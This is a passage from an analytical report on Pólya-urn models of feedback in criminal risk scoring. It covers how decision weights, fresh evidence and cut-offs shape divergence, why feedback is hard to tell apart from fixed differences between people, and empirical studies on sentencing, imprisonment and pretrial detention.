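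Most real groups would not start at 1/2. If everyone started at 0.2 instead, with the same total of two balls and k = 10, about 74% would end below 0.1 and 14% above 0.9, while the average would stay at 0.2. A heavy decision weight therefore turns a moderate risk that everyone shares into a very high risk for a minority and almost none for most of the rest.

The results depend only on the ratio of k to the starting number of balls. Starting with ten balls of each colour and adding one per draw gives the same results as starting with one of each and adding a tenth of a ball. A light weight can therefore describe either a decision with minor consequences or a person whose record is so long and mixed that one new entry barely changes it. Someone at their first arrest has little history, so the result carries more weight.

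Laufer chose the values of k to illustrate the range and did not estimate them from data. The heavy case is hard to reconcile with the published points sheets, because one high classification would have to raise the chance of another from 50% to 92%. A single item on those sheets raises the chance much less for most people, though it could raise it that much for someone just below a cut-off.

### How soon people diverge

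The speed of divergence follows from one calculation, which is also useful for other updating rules. Suppose the next result, X, has weight w. The new level is p + w(X − p). On average X − p is zero, and its variance is p(1 − p), so the average of the new level squared is p² + w²p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the average new level, which is still p, gives

expected new value of p(1 − p) = (1 − w²) × old value of p(1 − p)

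The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1, so it measures how unsettled a person's results still are. Because the average level never changes, the variance between people rises by the same amount that the average of p(1 − p) falls.

With weights of 1/(s + 1), 1/(s + 2) and so on, most of the terms cancel when the factors are multiplied together. After n assessments, the variance between people has reached

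n / (s + n)

of its final value. Aletti and Crimaldi (2019), in *The Rescaled Pólya Urn*, give a formula for the variance in the number of balls drawn of one colour, and dividing it by (s + n)² leads to the same answer.

| Share of the final variance | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 assessment | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| After 5 | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| After 10 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| After 20 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

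A heavy weight has most of its effect at the first decision. By the tenth assessment, new results count about as much with k = 10 as with k = 1, so the large difference between those two urns comes almost entirely from the first few draws. With k = 10, an agency that reviewed its classifications after five assessments would be too late to prevent much of the divergence.

A light weight creates the opposite problem, because the effect develops slowly and is easy to miss. The variance takes 20 assessments to reach half its final value, which would be 20 years on an annual schedule. Laufer plots the paths of 30 simulated people over 15 assessments. With k = 0.1, the standard deviation by then is about 0.07, compared with 0.11 in the long run, so the paths look more tightly bunched than the theoretical distribution plotted with them.

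### When the weight never shrinks

Laufer's decision weights fall with every assessment, but the weights in many scoring forms do not. Nevada's parole form counts misconduct in the past 12 months, and a guilty finding counts for the same 2 points in a person's tenth year in prison as in their first. A constant decision weight may describe such items better. Laufer does not examine this variant, so the figures for it are this report's own calculations.

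With a constant weight w, each assessment multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by 1 − w², so it shrinks towards zero and everyone ends up at 0 or 1. Since the average level cannot change, the share of people who end at 1 equals the level at which they all started. If a group begins at 0.3, eventually 30% will always be high and 70% will always be low.

Two published theorems agree with this result. Aletti and Crimaldi prove it for an urn in which old draws fade at a constant rate. Pemantle reports a more general test for urns where the number of added balls changes over time. The test uses the ratio of balls added at each draw to balls already in the urn. If the squares of these ratios have an infinite sum over all draws, the share of each colour ends at 0 or 1. (The printed theorem mentions only 1, but the surrounding discussion makes clear that both are possible.) In the basic urn,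 the ratios are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their squares have a finite sum. For a constant weight of 1/3, the urn has to grow by half at every draw, so every ratio is 1/2 and the sum is infinite.

When every decision has the same weight, a person's level can settle only at 0 or 1, where the next result is certain. At any level in between, the next classification moves it noticeably up or down, and these moves do not get smaller over time.

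Under a rule of this kind, a person's first result continues to affect their level even after its direct weight has almost disappeared, because it made similar later results more likely. With a weight of 1/3, the first result accounts directly for less than 1% of a person's level after ten assessments. But people whose first result was high will still have an average level of 2/3 at that point, compared with 1/3 for those whose first result was low.

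The order of results also matters when the weight is constant. In the basic urn, one high and one low result bring a person back to 1/2 in either order. With a constant weight of 1/3, a high followed by a low leaves them at 4/9, and a low followed by a high leaves them at 5/9.

The theorem about 0 and 1 is of little use for predicting results after a normal number of assessments. With w = 0.1, the expected value of p(1 − p) halves after 69 assessments. After ten, the standard deviation between people is 0.15, well below the basic urn's 0.26, even though the eventual outcome is more extreme. With w = 1/3, the expected value halves after only six assessments, and the standard deviation after ten is 0.42.

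### When each assessment brings fresh evidence

So far, a person's risk level has depended only on the starting point and later classifications. Real assessments usually add something else, such as a drug test, a new job or a birthday. Call this evidence fresh if it does not depend on how officials classified the person before. Suppose it points to a level q and has a share e in each update:

new p = (1 − w − e) × old p + w × latest result + e × q

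Aletti and Crimaldi study a rule of this form. They designed it for statistical tests on clustered data, such as tweets on a topic, where the mood of recent tweets affects the next one, but the same mathematics applies directly to risk scoring.

To find how far people spread, measure each person's distance from q. An update multiplies the old distance by 1 − e and then adds w times the difference between the result and its probability. Let V be the variance between people once it has stopped changing. The average level is then q, and the average of p(1 − p) is q(1 − q) − V, so

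V = (1 − e)² × V + w² × (q(1 − q) − V)

Solving for V gives

V = w² × q(1 − q) / (2e − e² + w²)

Aletti and Crimaldi's results imply the same formula. With q = 1/2, it gives these standard deviations:

| Share of fresh evidence (e) | Decision weight 0.1 | Decision weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

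Any amount of fresh evidence prevents permanent lock-in. People's levels keep moving, and Aletti and Crimaldi prove that everyone's share of high results approaches q in the long run. Two people whose levels are far apart this year may be in the opposite order 30 years later.

An agency that looked at everyone's scores on a single day could not tell from the amount of variation whether people had settled permanently. With w = 0.1 and e = 0.01, nobody settles permanently, but the standard deviation between people is 0.29, the same as in the long run of the basic urn, where everyone does.

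The amount of fresh evidence determines whether the return to q is fast enough to help anyone. Each assessment leaves a fraction 1 − e of the expected effect of an unlucky result. Half of the effect is gone after about three assessments if e is 0.2, seven if it is 0.1, and 69 if it is 0.01. With annual assessments, a mistake would in practice affect a person for life if e were 0.01.

The new evidence must also be independent of the earlier classification. If staff in a stricter unit detect more breaches because they watch more closely, the misconduct reports partly reflect that classification. In the extreme case, where new evidence always matches the person's current level, q equals p, the fresh-evidence term merges with the old level, and the rule reduces to the constant-weight rule, under which the level ends at 0 or 1.

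A form that counts only recent results can have a similar effect to fresh evidence, provided that something permanent remains. Suppose the urn always keeps its two original balls but adds balls only for the last r results. With r = 1, a person's level is 2/3 after a high result and 1/3 after a low one, and people move between the two indefinitely. The correlation between results falls by two-thirds with each further assessment. *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviours of autocorrelation function* examines such windows along with other kinds of fading memory, and finds that the correlations last longer as the window grows. The two permanent balls prevent lock-in here. Under the constant-weight rule, the starting level fades along with the old results, so it cannot keep pulling people back.

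If decision weights shrink, fresh evidence also changes the outcome, but very slowly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urns in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. Suppose fresh evidence pointing to 1/2 determines one assessment in ten, and the existing level determines the other nine. Franchini's formulas imply that everyone eventually reaches 1/2, but the urn must grow tenfold to remove about a fifth of a person's distance from it.

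### When a high classification lowers later risk

If treatment or good supervision makes a high classification less likely next time, people who start alike stay closer together. The simplest version is a form of Friedman's urn in which each draw adds one ball of the opposite colour. Someone who starts with a 1/2 chance of a high classification has a 1/3 chance after receiving one and a 1/4 chance after two in a row.

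Three highs in a row now have a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24, compared with 1/8 for independent coin tosses and 1/4 in the basic urn. The levels converge on 1/2. Working through the variance draw by draw gives a standard deviation between people of

1 / (2 × √(3(n + 2)))

after n assessments. It is 0.17 after the first, the same as in the basic urn, because the first step is equally large in both. By the tenth it has fallen to 0.08, whereas in the basic urn it has risen to 0.26.

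This version also assumes that a low classification raises later risk, perhaps because the person misses out on help. If a low classification instead leaves the level unchanged, and a high one lowers it, people again converge, but towards 0. With one ball of each colour at the start and a red ball added only after a high classification, the typical level would be about 0.2 after ten assessments.

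A decision can also have both effects at once, as in Friedman's general urn, where each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and β of the other. Everyone's level still returns to 1/2, but Pemantle reports that how it gets there changes when α is three times β. Below that ratio, the remaining differences between people behave like ordinary chance variation and shrink by about 68% each time the number of assessments grows tenfold. Above it, the differences shrink more slowly, and early results still determine who is ahead of whom. A modest benefit from treatment may therefore leave the effects of early luck visible for as long as the person is assessed.

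### When a high result leaves a bigger mark than a low one

The basic urn gives high and low results equal weight, but official records often do not. A parole revocation goes on file and can add points to a person's risk score for decades, while a year without incident may leave no entry. The urn can represent this difference if a high result adds two blue balls and a low result adds one red ball.

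When a high result carries more weight than a low one, the average level rises with each assessment. Starting from 1/2, a first high raises the level to 3/4 and a first low reduces it to 1/3, so the average is 0.54 after one assessment and 0.57 after two. According to Franchini, any such imbalance, however small, eventually makes the share of high results approach 1. Low results still occur occasionally, but their share of the total approaches zero.

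Franchini also points out that the patrol model by Ensign and colleagues has the same mathematical form. In that model, the balls represent recorded incidents, and the districts differ in how likely a patrol is to discover an incident. The district with the higher discovery rate ends up with nearly all the patrols, even if its rate is only slightly higher.

In real scoring, people age and old entries expire, which works against this upward movement. Whether scores rise or fall overall depends on which effect is larger, and a symmetrical urn cannot represent either effect.

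### Cut-offs and escalating penalties

In the basic urn, the chance of a high classification equals the share of blue balls. Cut-offs can make that chance change by more than the share does. Near the cut-off, a difference of a couple of points may take staff from nearly always classifying a person as low risk to nearly always classifying them as high risk.

Franchini explains how to find the outcome for any such rule. The share of highs tends to rise when the chance of a high is greater than the current share, and to fall when it is smaller. A share is stable if shares just below it tend to rise and shares just above it tend to fall. In Laufer's model the chance always equals the share, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall at any level, and the result depends entirely on luck. Even a slight departure from this equality can change the long-run outcome, which is a reason not to read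 much into the precise shape of the Beta distribution.

Pemantle gives an example that resembles a soft cut-off. You draw three balls with replacement instead of one, then add a ball of the majority colour. If the share of blue balls is x, the chance of adding another blue ball, which represents a high score, is 3x² − 2x³. After one high score, the share of blue balls is 2/3, but the chance of a second high is 74%. After two highs, the chance of a third is 84%, compared with 75% in the basic urn. The share of highs ends at 0 or 1 and cannot settle at 1/2. The chance that the first ten results are identical is 43%, more than twice that of the basic urn.

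With a rigid cut-off at 1/2, the first result would decide every later one. Inconsistency in how officials apply the cut-off can prevent this. Franchini describes a model in which customers ask three earlier buyers which product they chose, then follow the majority with a certain probability and otherwise choose the opposite. If that probability is below 5/6, the shares of the two products return to balance. Above 5/6, there are two stable outcomes. If risk classifications followed the majority of three past results 90% of the time, each person's share of high classifications would settle at either 15% or 85%. Chance first separates people in all these models, but under a cut-off it can also reverse that separation.

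A cut-off has little effect on people who are far from it. On Texas's parole scale, one extra point leaves a man with 4 points at moderate risk but moves a man with 6 points into the high category. Feedback through a cut-off is therefore probably concentrated among people with borderline scores.

Some features of scoring forms weaken the response instead. Nevada gives 2 points for two or more prior felony convictions, so a fifth conviction adds no points to that item. Franchini shows that in an urn model, if the influence of each colour grows less than in proportion to its number of balls, the colours' shares return to balance.

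Penalties that escalate with each high result have the opposite effect. Laufer mentions three-strikes laws, which require much harsher sentences after repeated convictions. Suppose the first high result adds one ball, the second adds two, and so on, with the same rule for low results. A theorem by Herman Rubin, which Pemantle reports, implies that each person's classification eventually stops changing. This depends on counting high and low results separately. If the number of added balls depends only on how many assessments the person has had, so that the tenth always adds ten, a person's chance of a high result can settle somewhere between 0 and 1.

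### The updating rules side by side

The table compares the rules for people who all start at 1/2. Where a rule allows a choice of weight, the first result has a weight of 1/3. The last column gives the chance that a person's first ten results are all high or all low, because ten assessments are closer to what most people experience than the infinite number in the theorems. The basic urn and the constant weight with fresh evidence both give 18%, although only the basic urn produces permanent differences. A short series of results may therefore not be enough to tell whether the differences between people are permanent or temporary.

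| Updating rule | Where people end up | First ten results all the same |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | All stay at 1/2 | 0.2% |
| Shrinking weight (basic urn) | Each at a different random level | 18% |
| Constant weight | Half at 0 and half at 1 | 33% |
| Constant weight, with a 10% share of fresh evidence pointing to 1/2 | Nobody settles, and all average 1/2 over time | 18% |
| Shrinking weight, with fresh evidence settling one assessment in ten | All at 1/2, very slowly | 13% |
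| Each result adds a ball of the opposite colour | All at 1/2, fairly quickly | almost 0% |
| A high adds two balls and a low adds one | All at 1 | 27% |
| Majority of three draws (soft cut-off) | Half at 0 and half at 1 | 43% |
| Each further high, or each further low, adds one ball more than the last | The same result every time from some point on | 35% |

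## Feedback or lasting differences between people

Unlike real people, everyone in the urn models starts out identical. Some people who come before a court are much more likely than others to reoffend, for reasons that existed before anyone assessed them. Their scores may spread out over ten assessments only because staff know little about each person at first and learn more over time. On this view, a good risk tool should produce diverging scores.

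The objection is hard to answer from the scores themselves, because feedback and fixed differences can produce exactly the same records.

### Two prisons with the same files

Suppose prison A follows Laufer's basic urn, with everyone starting at a 1/2 chance of a high classification. In prison B, classifications don't affect later ones. Each person there has a fixed chance, q, of a high classification at every assessment, and q is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

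In prison A, the chance of three highs in a row is 1/4, as in any basic urn. In prison B, a person with propensity q gets three highs with probability q³, and the average of q³ over all values from 0 to 1 is also 1/4. The average of q⁴ is 1/5, so for someone who already has three highs, the chance of a fourth is

(1/5) / (1/4) = 4/5

which is again the same as in prison A.

The match holds for every possible record. In prison B, the probability of a particular sequence with h highs in n assessments is the average of q^h × (1 − q)^(n − h). This equals h! × (n − h)! / (n + 1)!, the same as for the urn, so an auditor with every classification from both prisons could not tell them apart. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) states this equivalence as a theorem about coin tosses. If the coin's chance of heads is random and evenly distributed, the running count of heads behaves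 exactly like the count of one colour in Pólya's urn.

However, the figure of 4/5 means something different in each prison. In prison A, it is the man's own chance of another high result, which rose from 1/2 because of his three earlier results. In prison B, his own chance has never changed, and 4/5 is the average chance among people with his record. About 6% of them have a chance below 1/2 and have been unlucky.

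If officials erased the three classifications and undid all their consequences, the man's probability would return to 1/2 in prison A but would not change in prison B.

Laufer plots the risk levels of five simulated people. The lines spread apart and then level off, which Laufer says fits what we know about risk assessments. Prison B could produce the same plot if the lines showed a statistician's running estimate of each person's q. They would level off because the estimates were approaching the true values.

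### De Finetti's theorem

The match between the two prisons is one case of a general theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. *Exchangeable Hoeffding decompositions over finite sets* (2012) states that an infinite sequence of results from a finite set is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. For risk classifications, this means that any exchangeable process produces records with the same probabilities as a population in which each person has a fixed q and every assessment is an independent toss with that chance, and that only one distribution of q produces this match.

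For Pólya's urn, that distribution is the Beta distribution of long-run levels. Every decision weight Laufer considers therefore has a counterpart without feedback. The urn with k = 10 gives Laufer's most worrying result, but a prison could have the same files if classifications had no effect and 81% of people arrived with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The theorem also applies when both explanations are partly true. Suppose people's starting levels are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the basic urn's decision weights then apply to each person. Starting differences account for 60% of the eventual variance between people, and feedback for 40%. The results are still exchangeable, so a prison with no feedback and somewhat more varied fixed propensities would match them exactly. No analysis of the classifications alone could recover the 60/40 split.

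Exchangeability is a strict condition, though. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that time trends, learning effects and changing protocols can break it, and a prison system will usually have some of each. Pemantle calls the exchangeability of the basic urn "a stroke of luck". An urn with a constant decision weight is not exchangeable, nor is one where high results count for more than low ones. In those cases, the files contain some evidence about how they came about.

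### Accidents in munitions factories

Statisticians came across this problem long before anyone used risk tools in prisons. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, wanted to know whether repeated accidents among factory workers were just bad luck. One of their data sets covers almost 650 women who made six-inch shells, over five weeks:

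| Accidents | Women | Expected if all had the same constant risk | Expected if risks differed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 1 | 7 |

Equal and constant risk does not fit the data, since three times as many women as expected had three or more accidents. Greenwood and Yule thought that an accident might change a worker's later liability to accidents, or that workers might differ in liability from the beginning. They derived formulas for both, but the general formula for changing liability was too laborious for regular use. The formula for lasting differences was easy to fit and matched most of their data reasonably well. They did not treat this as proof, writing that "no doubt in reality both factors would be involved."

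A good fit could not have settled the question anyway. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, points out that Greenwood and Yule's distribution is the same as the one from a continuous-time version of Pólya's urn, in which every accident makes the next more likely. The shell workers' figures therefore support both explanations equally. In Feller's football example, the number of goals per game looks "contagious" either because one goal leads to more or because some teams are better than others. Feller thought that none of the distributions then in use could show that contagion was real, and that a combination of the two explanations would usually be closest to the truth.

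### Heckman's four urns

The accident tables only counted events over a single period. According to the economist James Heckman, Jerzy Neyman and Grace Bates showed in 1951 that separating the two explanations requires each person's history over time. The title of Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) names these explanations. State dependence means that an event changes a person's later chances, so an otherwise identical person who had not experienced it would behave differently. Heterogeneity means that people differ in unmeasured ways, and past events only reveal those differences.

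Heckman illustrates the possibilities with four kinds of urn, from which each person repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back:

| Urns | Do people start alike? | What changes the contents? | Does the past help predict the next draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical and fixed | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Different and fixed | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Reinforced | Yes | The person's own results | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | Random replacements, regardless of results | Yes, but less as time passes |

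Prison A has reinforced urns, while prison B has fixed urns that differ from person to person. Drifting urns would represent people whose lives change for reasons unrelated to their classification, such as an illness or a new relationship. Heckman notes that even with complete individual histories, one cannot tell reinforced urns from fixed ones if every draw adds the same number of balls and the proportions in the fixed urns follow a Beta distribution, as in prisons A and B.

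Heckman's own data concerned married women's employment. About two-thirds of the women in the seven-year sample had worked either throughout or not at all, a pattern that either feedback or lasting differences could produce. After accounting for unmeasured differences, Heckman found that past work still made later work more likely among women aged 45 to 59, but had only a weak effect among those aged 30 to 44. Estimates that accounted poorly for those differences greatly exaggerated the effect.

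The same two errors could easily arise in studies of risk scores. Someone with a high propensity is likely to have had high scores before and to get them again, so a simple comparison across people makes past scores look more influential than they are. Giving each person their own baseline avoids this, but it can understate the influence of past scores when histories are short. Heckman warns that with only two periods, the simplest version of this method cannot produce a positive estimate, even if the true effect is positive. Many people have only two or three comparable assessments, so finding no feedback among them might be very weak evidence that none exists.

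### Past and future offending

Criminologists took up the question because people who have offended before are more likely to offend again. Nagin and Paternoster (1991), in *On the Relationship of Past and Future Participation in Delinquency*, used three rounds of data on the same people. Earlier delinquency still predicted later delinquency after they allowed for unmeasured differences between people, and they concluded that state dependence was the main reason. They suggested that offending once lowers a person's inhibitions about doing it again.

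A year later, *Stability of Criminal Potential From Childhood to Adulthood* (Nagin and Farrington, 1992) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using the conviction records of 403 males from a working-class area of London whom researchers had followed since they were about eight. Stable differences between individuals largely explained the link between convictions at different ages, from 10 to 31. Nagin worked on both studies, so the disagreement is unlikely to reflect rival schools of thought. The studies differed in their samples, periods and measures of offending, and both results depend on a statistical adjustment for unobserved traits.

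The later review by Nagin and Paternoster (2000), *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, accepts both processes as possible sources of continuity in offending and explains what each implies about other events in a person's life. If a stable trait such as low self-control causes both crime and unemployment, the two will go together even if losing a job has no effect on crime. Employment would then be a useful item on a risk form. In Laufer's example, the man might still lose his job because of the curfew, but losing it would not make him more likely to offend.

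This research tests whether one offence leads to another, so it doesn't directly measure feedback from risk scores. Committing a crime could make the next one easier without any official being involved, which would be state dependence but not an effect of the tool. Conversely, parole scoring that adds points for custody level can raise a person's later score even if stable differences between people explain all offending.

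### New offences and old classifications as evidence

The urn's updating rule can be a good way to learn about someone, depending on what counts as a draw. *A nonparametric urn-based approach to interacting failing systems* (2010) uses it for credit risk. The starting balls represent what is already known about a group's chance of default. Each default adds white balls, and each borrower who does not default adds black ones. The urn represents a belief that changes with these outcomes, even if the borrowers' actual risk stays the same.

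The same reasoning applies to offending. Suppose staff know nothing about a man's yearly chance of committing an offence and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If he offends in the first year, they should raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, the same change as in the basic urn. If he does not, they should lower it to 1/3.

But Laufer's formula updates on the latest classification. In the paper's parole example, the officer also observes at each meeting whether the person has broken any rules, but that observation has no separate term in the formula. The difference is crucial, because a classification usually contains nothing that its authors did not already know. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, makes this clear. For the odds that a man will reoffend, it says:

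new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if he will reoffend) / (chance of the evidence if he will not)

Suppose a man is as likely to reoffend as not, and staff then learn a fact about him that is three times as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't. The odds that he will reoffend become 3 to 1, or 75%, and staff classify him as high risk. A year later they have learned nothing new. Once the original fact is counted, the classification is equally likely whether or not he will reoffend, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. If the form treats the classification as further evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting it again raises them to 27 to 1, or 96%, even though staff still know only the one fact.

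An earlier classification adds evidence if the person who made it knew something the later assessor does not. A custody level, for example, may reflect months of daily observation. Recording the behaviour itself would still be safer, because a later assessor could check it and would be less likely to count it twice. An old score can also be carried forward without double counting, as in California's running total, which adds each year's conduct only once.

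Even recorded misconduct is weaker evidence than it seems if the earlier classification affected how closely staff were watching. Take the invented detection rates used earlier, 10% in an ordinary unit and 30% in a stricter one. Compare a prisoner who breaks four rules a year with one who breaks a single rule:

| Record for the year | Ordinary unit | Stricter unit |
|---|---|---|
| At least one guilty finding | 3.4 times as likely for the frequent rule-breaker | 2.5 times as likely for the frequent rule-breaker |
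| No guilty findings | 1.4 times as likely for the occasional rule-breaker | 2.9 times as likely for the occasional rule-breaker |

A guilty finding should therefore add fewer points in the stricter unit, and a year without one should earn more credit there. Nevada's misconduct item adds 2 points for a guilty finding in either unit.

### What could separate the explanations

If propensities are fixed, the order of a person's results carries no information, so any effect of order is evidence against that explanation. Suppose a high classification adds two balls to the urn and a low one adds only one. The probability of a high followed by a low is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability of a low followed by a high is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among 2,400 people, 300 would be classified high then low, and 400 low then high. With fixed propensities, the two orders would be equally common. Heckman credits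 Bates and Neyman with recognizing that the two explanations can be told apart when the additions are unequal, provided that nothing else is changing the urns.

Other order effects are harder to detect. With a constant decision weight of 1/3, the first two results cannot show an order effect, because high–low and low–high are equally likely. A difference appears only with the third result, when low–high–high has a probability of 5/54 and high–low–high has a probability of 4/54. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 93 would have the first sequence and 74 the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A convincing test would need several thousand people with complete records.

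An order effect would not prove feedback either, because drifting urns also make recent results more informative than old ones. The assessment form can do the same. If staff reassess people every year with an item that covers the past two years, consecutive scores will reflect some of the same events and resemble each other even if no classification has any effect. The absence of order effects would not rule out feedback, since the basic urn has feedback but no order effects. Data from real reassessments can still narrow the possibilities.

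Chance variation in early decisions gives a much clearer test. If each prison decided the first classification of 1,200 people by lottery, 600 would get a high and 600 a low. In prison A, 400 of those given a high would get a high again at the second assessment, compared with 200 of those given a low. In prison B, 300 people in each group would get a high, because the lottery result is unrelated to anyone's propensity.

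This test also works if people differ and feedback operates at the same time. Under the updating rule, a person classified as high ends up exactly the decision weight above where a low classification would have left them, whatever their starting level. The difference between the lottery groups at the next assessment therefore measures that weight. Prisons and courts do not classify people by lottery, but some assign cases almost at random to stricter or more lenient officials, and researchers have used this to estimate how harsher treatment affects people.

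## Whether harsher treatment raises later risk

The urn models are built so that a high classification makes another more likely. Decisions can produce this effect only if officials treat people differently because of their classification and that treatment raises their later scores. Harsher treatment could raise a later score by making people more likely to offend, by making officials more likely to catch and punish them, or just by adding an entry to their file. Studies of several kinds of harsher treatment have found much less consistent effects on crime than on records.

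### Longer sentences in Philadelphia

Laufer's own evidence comes from the undergraduate thesis, which tested whether people who received longer sentences later received more prison time than people with similar records. The study covers the first 12,066 case summaries from 2011 in Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas, which tries felonies and other serious cases. Philadelphia had not historically used algorithms to decide sentences, so the study measures the effect of sentence length, not of a risk score.

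To make people comparable, Laufer used court histories to work out the scores they would have had on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Laufer also controlled for past arrests and convictions, age, sex, race, guilty pleas and the seriousness of the current offence, then used a linear regression to estimate how many days of later sentences were associated with each extra day of the maximum sentence. Laufer repeated the analysis for people with a single conviction for the same drug-dealing offence, to check whether the first result only reflected differences between crimes.

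| | All convictions | Single drug-dealing conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,215 | 1,473 |
| Days of later sentences per extra day | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.8% | 3.3% |

On the first estimate, a sentence one year longer is associated with about 47 more days of later sentences, or 0.129 days for each extra day. Laufer concludes that someone sentenced to an extra day can expect to spend more than one extra day in prison over their lifetime. The compounding would be modest, however. If each later day had the same effect in turn, one extra day would become 1 + 0.129 + 0.129² + … = 1.15 days in total, 15% more than the judge imposed.

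The estimate may not reflect an effect of the sentence, because judges did not assign sentence lengths at random. They know things that the court summaries leave out. Laufer mentions juvenile records, which are mostly closed to researchers, and differences between crimes of the same legal grade. A man with a bad juvenile record might receive a longer sentence and also be more likely to offend again, even if the sentence had no effect on him.

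The statistical controls probably remove little of this problem. A low R² does not by itself make an average effect wrong, since individual futures are hard to predict. But an R² of 0.8% means that the controls captured almost nothing of what distinguishes people with more later prison time from people with less. (The F-statistic printed with it implies about 2.4%, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, but both are small.)

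Another difficulty is that the length of the follow-up period depends on the sentence. Laufer counts later sentences until two years after the end of the minimum term, so the study follows a man with a one-year minimum for three years after sentencing and a man with no minimum for two. The first man has an extra year in which to receive a new sentence, including one for a case that was already open. The bias could also go the other way, because a man who stays in prison beyond his minimum spends part of the two years locked up.

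Laufer also tried follow-up periods of one to five years and found that the estimated effect became smaller and less statistically significant as the period lengthened. He calls this unsurprising, since people are most likely to reoffend soon after release. But the totals are cumulative, so if new sentences only became rarer, the difference between people with long and short sentences would stop growing, not shrink as it did. People with shorter sentences may have caught up, which would be hard to reconcile with disadvantage that compounds over a lifetime.

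### Prison or probation

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges send people to prison more readily than others. Researchers can use this chance variation to separate feedback from lasting differences between people. Their estimates apply to borderline cases, in which the choice of judge determined the outcome. A risk score is also most likely to change a decision in these cases.

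Harding, Morenoff and colleagues (2017), in *Short- and long-term effects of imprisonment on future felony convictions*, applied this method to everyone sentenced for a felony in Michigan between 2003 and 2006. They compared prison with probation and measured outcomes from release, so that time in prison did not count as time without offending. The table gives the effect of a prison sentence three years after release, in percentage points. A technical violation means breaking a rule of supervision without a new felony conviction.

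| Outcome | Nonwhite people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Any return to prison | +18 | +19 |
| Return for a technical violation | +17 | +13 |
| Return on a new sentence | +3 (not significant) | +8 |
| New felony conviction | −3 (not significant) | +4 (not significant) |

Harding and colleagues found that prison made people far more likely to go back to prison but did not clearly make them more likely to be convicted of another felony. They attribute most of the difference to parole. Officers supervise parolees more closely than people on probation, and parolees can return to prison for minor conduct that would not send someone else there.

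Another possible explanation is that prosecutors may not bother to charge a parolee with a minor felony if a technical violation will send them back to prison anyway. Prison would then appear to reduce convictions for minor felonies. Harding and colleagues instead found a slight increase in these convictions, and a small decrease in convictions for more serious felonies among nonwhite people.

The last two rows for white people show a more direct sign of feedback. Their chance of returning to prison on a new sentence rose by 8 percentage points, although the rise in felony convictions was small enough to be due to chance. Harding and colleagues suspect that judges are more willing to imprison someone who has been in prison before. If so, one prison sentence makes another more likely even if it doesn't lead the person to commit more crime.

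The results are very different when measured from the day of sentencing. After one year, about 86% of those sent to prison were still there and had little opportunity to return. After three years, prison had no significant overall effect on new prison admissions among nonwhite people, but raised them by about 7 percentage points among white people. By five years, the extra returns more than offset the effect of the time people had spent locked up.

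Some research finds that prison increases crime. Mueller-Smith (2015), in *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, reports that incarceration prevented a modest amount of crime while people were locked up but increased crime by more after their release. People also moved into new kinds of crime after release, especially property and drug offences. Each additional year of incarceration reduced employment after release by 3.6 percentage points. Among felony defendants with stable earnings before the charge who were incarcerated for a year or more, employment fell by at least 24 points. On forms that score employment history, losing a job could raise a person's score even if it did not lead to crime.

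The conviction itself may matter more than the choice between prison and probation. Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, studied felony cases in Virginia with randomly assigned judges. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a conviction without any time in custody raised the likelihood of a new charge by 66% within a year and 47% within seven years, compared with a dismissal. Incarceration reduced new charges relative to such a conviction in the first year, when most of the people sentenced to it were locked up, but the researchers found no evidence of a reduction after that.

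New charges partly reflect how prosecutors treat people with a record, so offending may have increased less than charges did. The researchers suggest that prosecutors may be more willing to charge someone who has a recent conviction, and they recommend weakening "feedback loops within the penal system" such as automatic increases in charges or sentences. A second conviction counts the same way in a risk score whether it resulted from more crime or from a stricter prosecutor.

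### Detention before trial

Detention before trial can also change a person's record without changing how much crime they commit. Laufer cites a 2018 study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, which compared defendants whose bail judges differed in how often they detained people. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced formal employment, but it had no net effect on future crime.

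A guilty plea becomes a prior conviction, which the PSA counts at every later arrest. So two people who are equally likely to offend could have different scores at their next arrest because one of them waited for trial in jail and accepted a plea deal to get out. The feedback is strongest if a high score contributed to the detention.

The absence of a net effect on crime may result from fewer offences during detention and more afterwards. In their slides on recent research, *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, Loeffler and Nagin describe emerging evidence that pretrial detention increases reoffending. They report no comparable change in the evidence on imprisonment after conviction.

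### Prison security levels

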